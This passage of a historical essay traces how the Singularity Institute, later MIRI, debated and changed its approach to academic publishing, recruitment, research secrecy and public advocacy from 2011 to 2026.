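1. Interest intelligent people whom cheaper methods do not reach. Many of them are busy and read only what has passed peer review, or find papers better organised than blog posts.
2. Save time on explanations, since the staff cannot have a personal conversation with everyone who is interested.
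3. Gain prestige and credibility, which matter to many of the people the institute wants to influence.
4. Show that the institute can do serious research. Blog posts and secret work do not prove this to most people.
5. Make the staff write more clearly, and connect their ideas more thoroughly to existing research.

Later in the exchange he said he "didn't even think to mention 'to produce original research'". He declined to add it, although he said papers sometimes served that purpose. The strategic plan he had largely written the previous August included a promise to donors that publishing more research would make direct progress on the mission. He now said that the staff did almost all of their Friendly AI research in ways other than writing papers.

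Muehlhauser also wrote that he no longer agreed with either of his 2011 posts, the one for journals or the one against them. He did not list what had changed, but his reasons no longer included donors' money, which had been his first in March 2011. They no longer included criticism either, though he did say that peer review often improves a paper. He had also narrowed what he meant by prestige to whether certain people would find the institute credible enough to read, and he did not care about its average standing in academia.

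He asked Vance to imagine a busy academic who received *Creating Friendly AI* from one person and his chapter with Helm from another. He thought the chapter looked "much less crankish", even though nobody involved had a post at an elite university. Vance suspected that most people who refused to read unrefereed work had some other reason and would not take the institute seriously anyway. Yudkowsky had made the same argument about credentials before, and neither Vance nor her correspondent gave an example that could settle it.

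Vance's other suggestion, which was harder to dismiss, was that the staff could write better blog posts if the existing ones were disorganised and lacked references. Muehlhauser replied that this would take more effort than she supposed. Yudkowsky found such work very difficult, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* cites nobody, although philosophers had been discussing the same questions for centuries. A reader saw this as a reason for Yudkowsky to write papers, because the discipline would make him a better scholar and stop him from reinventing other people's ideas.

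Vance was right that a careful web document could achieve much of what Muehlhauser wanted. It could explain the institute's views, save the staff time and make them write clearly. Peer review was necessary mainly for the third purpose and for the busy readers in the first. Muehlhauser answered that someone who had already found the references and organised the argument might as well submit the result. That makes sense if the paper is nearly finished and the journal is reasonable, which is close to what he had recommended in December.

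Both of them liked Muehlhauser's recent proposal for a scholarly wiki on AI risk as a way to explain the basics. Vance thought it would solve most of the problems she had listed. It would also keep a public record, unlike private conversations. Muehlhauser said writers could turn parts of papers into wiki articles, or combine articles into papers, with little extra work.

A reader of Karnofsky's critique had meanwhile asked why donors should support Muehlhauser's papers in particular. Muehlhauser replied that some people liked his earlier ones and thought he was writing about the most important topic in the world. The reader explained that the papers had seemed "fluffy" because they argued for things he found obvious, such as the likelihood of human-level AI before 2100, so he had thought of them more as outreach than as research. But he could see a strong case for funding them as outreach,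 because journalists and conference organisers call on people who have published.

Others thought outreach was too modest a goal. In the later thread, a defender of the institute said it had started publishing only to attract talent and improve its public image. A critic answered that it was then "doing the right thing for the wrong reason". He did not expect the institute to build the first advanced AI, so he thought it could affect the outcome only by influencing the people who might. Because those people read academic work, he argued, publishing should be the institute's main purpose. Muehlhauser had told Yudkowsky something similar in March 2011.

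### Who came in through papers

Muehlhauser's most important claim was that papers had already brought in valuable people. He was gradually surveying people who worked to reduce threats to human survival, and he said many of them had been "hugely influenced" by Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* or by Bostrom's article "Astronomical Waste". In that article, Bostrom argued that preventing human extinction matters far more than speeding up progress because so many people could live in the future.

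Vance asked for names. Muehlhauser was still collecting the data and did not have permission to share it, but he thought Nick Beckstead and Jason Gaverick Matheny would not mind being named. He believed both had come to the subject through "Astronomical Waste".

Beckstead was a useful person to have attracted. By the time Muehlhauser replied to Karnofsky, he had worked with Beckstead, Shulman and Christiano on the outline of a paper making the case for AI risk without relying on an intelligence explosion. Beckstead had also commented on a draft of Karnofsky's critique.

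Another person in the discussion said that Bostrom's papers had made him much more interested in the subject, though they were not his only route into it. He thought this was mainly because the papers were clear, rigorous and self-contained, and partly because they were peer-reviewed. Someone else said only that Bostrom's writings had partly drawn him to the subject.

These cases show that a paper can recruit someone, and Vance had offered little to rule that out. But they are poor evidence about how often it happens. Muehlhauser questioned people who had already joined the cause, so he could not learn how many others had read the same papers and lost interest. The two volunteers were LessWrong readers who had chosen to comment on a post about papers. None of the four cases involved a paper by the institute's staff. "Astronomical Waste" was by Bostrom, a professional philosopher, so its success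 was a better argument for supporting him than for asking former interns to write like him.

Yudkowsky's two Oxford chapters would have been more relevant, but Muehlhauser did not name anyone they had brought in. The chapters also appeared in a book that Bostrom co-edited, so their effect is hard to separate from that of Oxford's name.

Vance's evidence suggested the opposite. She wrote that Salamon was the only one of the institute's directors and staff with an academic background, and that Salamon had left her doctorate to work there. Vance knew of no idea that had entered the community through a paper, whereas several had come from science fiction. She admitted that she had not analysed in depth how people arrived. Another weakness in her evidence is that the institute had published very little in academic venues before 2012, so it could hardly have recruited many people that way.

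Muehlhauser himself credited methods other than papers with some of the institute's best recruits. In his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, he wrote that the Singularity Summit had brought in Chalmers as well as Tomer Kagan, a donor who joined the board. He called the *Harry Potter* story surprisingly good at catching the attention of mathematicians and computer scientists. A reader asked what evidence he had for this, much as Vance had asked about papers.

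The institute most needed mathematicians, and an ethical argument like Bostrom's gives them no problem to work on. One reader of Vance's post hoped for mathematical results, which the reader thought were the only way to make real progress towards a provably Friendly AI. Another suggested starting with a limitation of AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning agent, which does not treat itself as part of the world it is learning about. The first step would be to invent a learning program that does, and that can read and rewrite its own code. The next steps would be to prove that it learns nearly as well as possible, and then to find a version that a real computer could run.

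The reader who proposed this worked on medical imaging and guessed he had spent eight hours in total thinking about such programs. The first reader told him he was probably at least as qualified as anyone on the institute's staff.

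## From December 2012: mathematics workshops, and what became of the papers

The Singularity Institute tried to produce mathematics in November 2012, five months after LessWrong's members had asked for it. From 11 to 17 November, Yudkowsky, Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked on a single problem in Friendly AI at the institute's headquarters in Berkeley. In December the institute told its supporters that it would "pivot to research".

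It could do so because it had shed most of its other work. The Center for Applied Rationality was now a separate charity with its own fundraiser. Singularity University, which taught courses on new technology, had bought the Singularity Summit. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the sale also required the institute to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a future team of Friendly AI researchers.

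Muehlhauser wrote in the newsletter that the institute had spent 12 years mostly building a movement, and that the community was now large enough to contain qualified researchers, if donors would pay for them. On the fundraising page, where MIRI offered to match $115,000 in gifts, the staff counted more than 30 research papers since the founding and 11 new publications in 2012. They had expected only eight peer-reviewed publications that year, so the 11 presumably include some that were not peer-reviewed.

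The 2011 plan had already made published research the first priority. The institute now also promised to spend a much larger share of donations on research and to recruit "top-level math talent".

### A week on truth and probability

The staff held the November workshop mainly to find out how large a team should be and whether the problem was tractable. They thought a significant result within a week was unlikely, but the four participants got one. They estimated that it was worth one to three papers.

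The result concerns what a formal system can express about itself. Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent mathematical language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define its own notion of truth. If it could, it would contain a sentence meaning "this sentence is false", which can be neither true nor false. An AI that rewrites itself faces a related problem, because it has to judge whether it can trust the conclusions of a system much like its own.

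The four replaced truth with probability. Suppose a reasoner gives every sentence a probability and can talk about those probabilities. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 1". If the reasoner gives G a probability of 0.9 and knows this, it can be certain that G is true, so it should have given G a probability of 1. If it gives G a probability of 1 and knows this exactly, it can be certain that G is false.

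The solution is to let the reasoner know its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly. It can then give G a probability of 1, be certain that this probability is above 0.999 or any other number below 1, and still believe that the probability is less than 1. MIRI (2013) called the new logic a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

When the staff posted a draft of a recent mathematical result on their blog, Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians commented within hours. A year earlier, Muehlhauser had praised Gowers's Polymath Project as a model for research without journals. None of the institute's papers on strategy or ethics had drawn such attention from strangers so quickly. But Gowers was reading a draft on a website, so the episode is evidence for the value of doing mathematics, not for the value of peer review.

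### What the institute stopped writing

The staff spent dozens of hours planning between January and March 2013 and consulted more than 20 outside advisers. On 13 April they announced that they would do less public outreach and shift their research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI.

| Kind of research | Example | Plan for 2013 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining existing ideas | The two Springer chapters | Little new investment | Enough already existed or was on the way, including a book by Bostrom |
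| Strategy, or how AI may develop and what to do about it | Shulman and Bostrom on evolution | A minority of the research budget | Few people could do it, and it rests on assumptions many academics reject |
| Philosophy of Friendly AI | Yudkowsky's essay on CEV | Lower priority than mathematics | Good work was hard to buy and slow to interest academics |
| Mathematics of Friendly AI | The new probabilistic logic | First priority | Mathematicians can work on a clear problem whether or not they share the institute's worries |

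MIRI called the explanatory papers highly useful because thousands of people read them on the institute's website and the staff sent them to dozens of interested contacts each month, not because many people found them in journals or books. Vance had made a similar argument in June 2012, when she asked why the staff bothered with journals.

The verdict on books was premature, though, because the hardcover containing both chapters came out on the same day as the announcement. Chapters on strategy and ethics had been the staff's main academic project for about two years, and they stopped being the priority before the printed book could have had any effect.

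The institute also gave up competing for prestige in its outreach. The staff wrote that they could not match the standing of Oxford, whose Future of Humanity Institute was doing more of this work, or Cambridge, which had a new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. This was a considerable retreat, because prestige had been one of Muehlhauser's reasons for writing papers.

The staff expected later workshops to cost about $5,000 each, a quarter of what they had paid Briggs for one paper on decision theory. They preferred workshops to hiring because they could try different problems and people at little expense. MIRI's *2013 in Review* of Friendly AI research, a companion to the institute's annual review, counts 227 serious applications between June and December, with 47 still undecided. The staff considered 60 applicants promising, and 23 of those attended.

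Nate Soares attended a workshop after teaching himself the mathematics from textbooks on the institute's list of recommended courses. He became executive director in 2015.

### Muehlhauser's review of the papers

In MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Muehlhauser wrote that he thought the institute's writing on strategy had largely achieved its goals, but he had no quantitative way to check. He gave page views but no citation counts. His post "When Will AI Be Created?" had about 15,500 unique views, and an interview with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had about 13,500. Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a long paper on the speed of self-improvement, had about 3,500. These figures leave out PDF downloads, so they probably understate how many people read the papers.

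His goals had changed again since June 2012. He now wanted to test the institute's assumptions, learn things that would affect its strategy, help other researchers contribute, build relationships with them, and explain parts of the institute's position. The first goal in effect brought back criticism, which was missing from his 2012 list. He no longer mentioned prestige.

He found that interviews with experts served several of these goals and took the least staff time. Each took a few hours, while a detailed blog post took 10 to 60. The institute published 16 interviews in the second half of 2013, and he planned at least four a month for 2014.

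He also partly reversed the decision of April 2013. He now thought explaining what the institute already knew was more valuable for the effort than new strategy research, because he and the Oxford group still had a large backlog of ideas that nobody had written up clearly. But he relied on Bostrom for much of the explaining. The institute's staff spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and planned to promote it and write a reading guide. In April 2011 a commenter had suggested leaving journals to Oxford, and the institute was now largely leaving its most important book to Oxford too.

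Muehlhauser reported that professors "are not yet knocking down our door" to ask which papers they could write. Graduate students were asking, so he planned to publish short project descriptions for them.

Some of the delayed papers eventually came out. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's "Why We Need Friendly AI" appeared in *Think* in early 2014, after nearly two years of announcements. The arms-race project, which had not appeared in the Springer book, became "Racing to the Precipice", a paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that the institute listed among its work intended for journals.

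A note in the online copy of the December 2012 newsletter now warns that the findings of Armstrong and Sotala's study of AI predictions rest on an error in the dataset. The study had seemed the most factual of the 2012 papers, and publishing it in conference proceedings had not exposed the mistake.

### Technical papers

MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (11 June 2014) promised an overview of the open technical problems in Friendly AI to help potential researchers start work. MIRI put recruitment ahead of building an academic field wherever the two conflicted, because it was then the only place offering full-time jobs in this research. It also planned to publish Yudkowsky's Sequences as a book, since the people who had contributed most to the research had read and been influenced by them. No one had shown that the Springer chapters were as effective at recruiting researchers.

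The institute continued to publish peer-reviewed work. In 2016 its researchers and associates helped write two papers for the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a leading venue in the field. Both papers presented technical results for specialists, as quartz had asked for in 2011.

Reviewers from the Open Philanthropy Project, formerly GiveWell Labs, examined the institute's technical work that year. They were critical and found some of the papers unimpressive. They excluded the one paper that the institute had written mainly for academic publication. Shulman bet a sceptic $1,000 that the next review would be more favourable, and he won.

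### Research kept private

On 22 November 2018 Soares announced that most of the institute's results would stay private unless the staff decided to release them. In MIRI's *2018 Update* he called this policy "nondisclosed-by-default".

He was partly worried that research on safety might help someone build a dangerous AI. He compared interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible error in a calculation and can't be used to make a computer faster, with probability theory, which became central to machine learning. Publishing the institute's ideas might do harm if they turned out to be more like probability theory, and it could take years to find out.

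Soares said this worry also stopped researchers from following their own ideas. They reported thinking more freely at the institute's closed retreats. This evidence comes from people who already shared the worry, but it gave him a reason for secrecy even if most of the secrets were harmless. He also wanted his colleagues to spend their time on new results instead of explaining half-finished ones.

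In a footnote, Soares complained that he knew of no venue in AI where an author could say that he used to be confused about something and was now slightly less so. Such progress tends to sound obvious once stated. He thought that his own academic papers poorly explained what had confused him, and he apologised for this. In 2012 Muehlhauser had expected that writing papers would make the staff write more clearly, but in Soares's experience it had made the writing less clear.

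Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get criticism and raise money. The institute had not adopted it earlier for these reasons, but money was now less of a problem. Jack Clark, the policy director of OpenAI, told Axios (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018) that the experiment would at least show others what happens when a research group adopts such a policy.

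Two years later Soares reported that the main private project, begun in 2017, had "largely failed". The project had aimed to find a foundation for safe AI that did not depend on the usual machine learning methods. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he said he could not tell whether the fault lay in the theory, the difficulty of the problem or the way his team had worked on it. Secrecy meant that few outsiders could help him find the cause, though it may have had nothing to do with the failure itself. The institute still released some work, including a paper in the *Journal of Applied Logics*, but warned that this work was not typical of its research as a whole.

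The institute continued to receive funding. Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million in 2020, nearly nine times what the institute was spending per year when Karnofsky first interviewed its staff.

### The turn to the public

In 2023 the institute changed direction again. The following January Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that researchers were very unlikely to learn how to make advanced AI safe in time. He added that politicians and the public had responded to the danger better than the staff expected after the release of ChatGPT. The institute would therefore put policy and communications ahead of research and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In May *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) used the blunter phrase "Shut it Down" for this objective.

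One staff member disagreed in a note to Bourgon's post. They thought research was still what the institute did best, and that building an academic consensus and persuading decision-makers at AI companies would achieve more than making philosophical arguments to the public.

Readers also argued about academic publishing, in terms that would have been familiar in 2011. One asked how posting the institute's views on LessWrong instead of in peer-reviewed journals would convince a much wider audience. Another answered that academic publication is ten to a hundred times slower than placing an article in the press, and that forum posts reach decision-makers surprisingly often. A third replied that the institute had held these views for decades, which was plenty of time to publish them.

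Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list in 2025. MIRI (2025) reported that millions of people had seen interviews with them and that members of Congress had said the book influenced them. About seven employees worked on communications. A separate team wrote papers and a draft treaty on how governments could halt the development of superintelligence. The institute kept only a small amount of technical research on making AI safe.

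The same appeal describes technical research as the institute's main focus from 2000 to about 2022. This is hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's letter of December 2012, or with Bourgon's history, in which building communities was the top priority from about 2006 to 2012.

By late 2026 MIRI was using its blog to promote a channel for AI news and a memo on Chinese statements about AI. The blog also covered a workshop on AI governance at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Academic conferences still had a place, but the subject had changed from how to make an intelligence explosion go well to how to stop one.

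### Later judgements

People who look back on Muehlhauser's years tend to praise his management more than his papers. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, compiled by an outsider, credits him with making the institute more professional and improving its reputation with donors, and also mentions better relations with AI researchers. Papers may have contributed to these improvements, but so did the bookkeeping, monthly reports and strategic plan.

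In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked which past projects had been the institute's biggest successes. An employee, giving a personal opinion, named the new book and the mathematical research on the foundations of AI, whose ideas had become basic to wider discussions of agency. The employee said that a later research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The reply did not mention the chapters of 2011 and 2012, but this is weak evidence about their value, since the question was about the biggest successes and few people at the institute remembered those years.

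The reader had also wanted a list of outputs and costs, much as Karnofsky had wanted measurable results in 2012. The employee answered that the institute was asking for money only from donors willing to support varied experiments, most of which might fail, and that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give it less.

Enough donors accepted these terms. The winter appeal of 2025 raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). That was short of the $6 million goal but more than any earlier appeal had raised. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. The larger donors whom the institute thanked by name included Edwin Evans, who had put up matching money in 2010, before the first Springer abstract.
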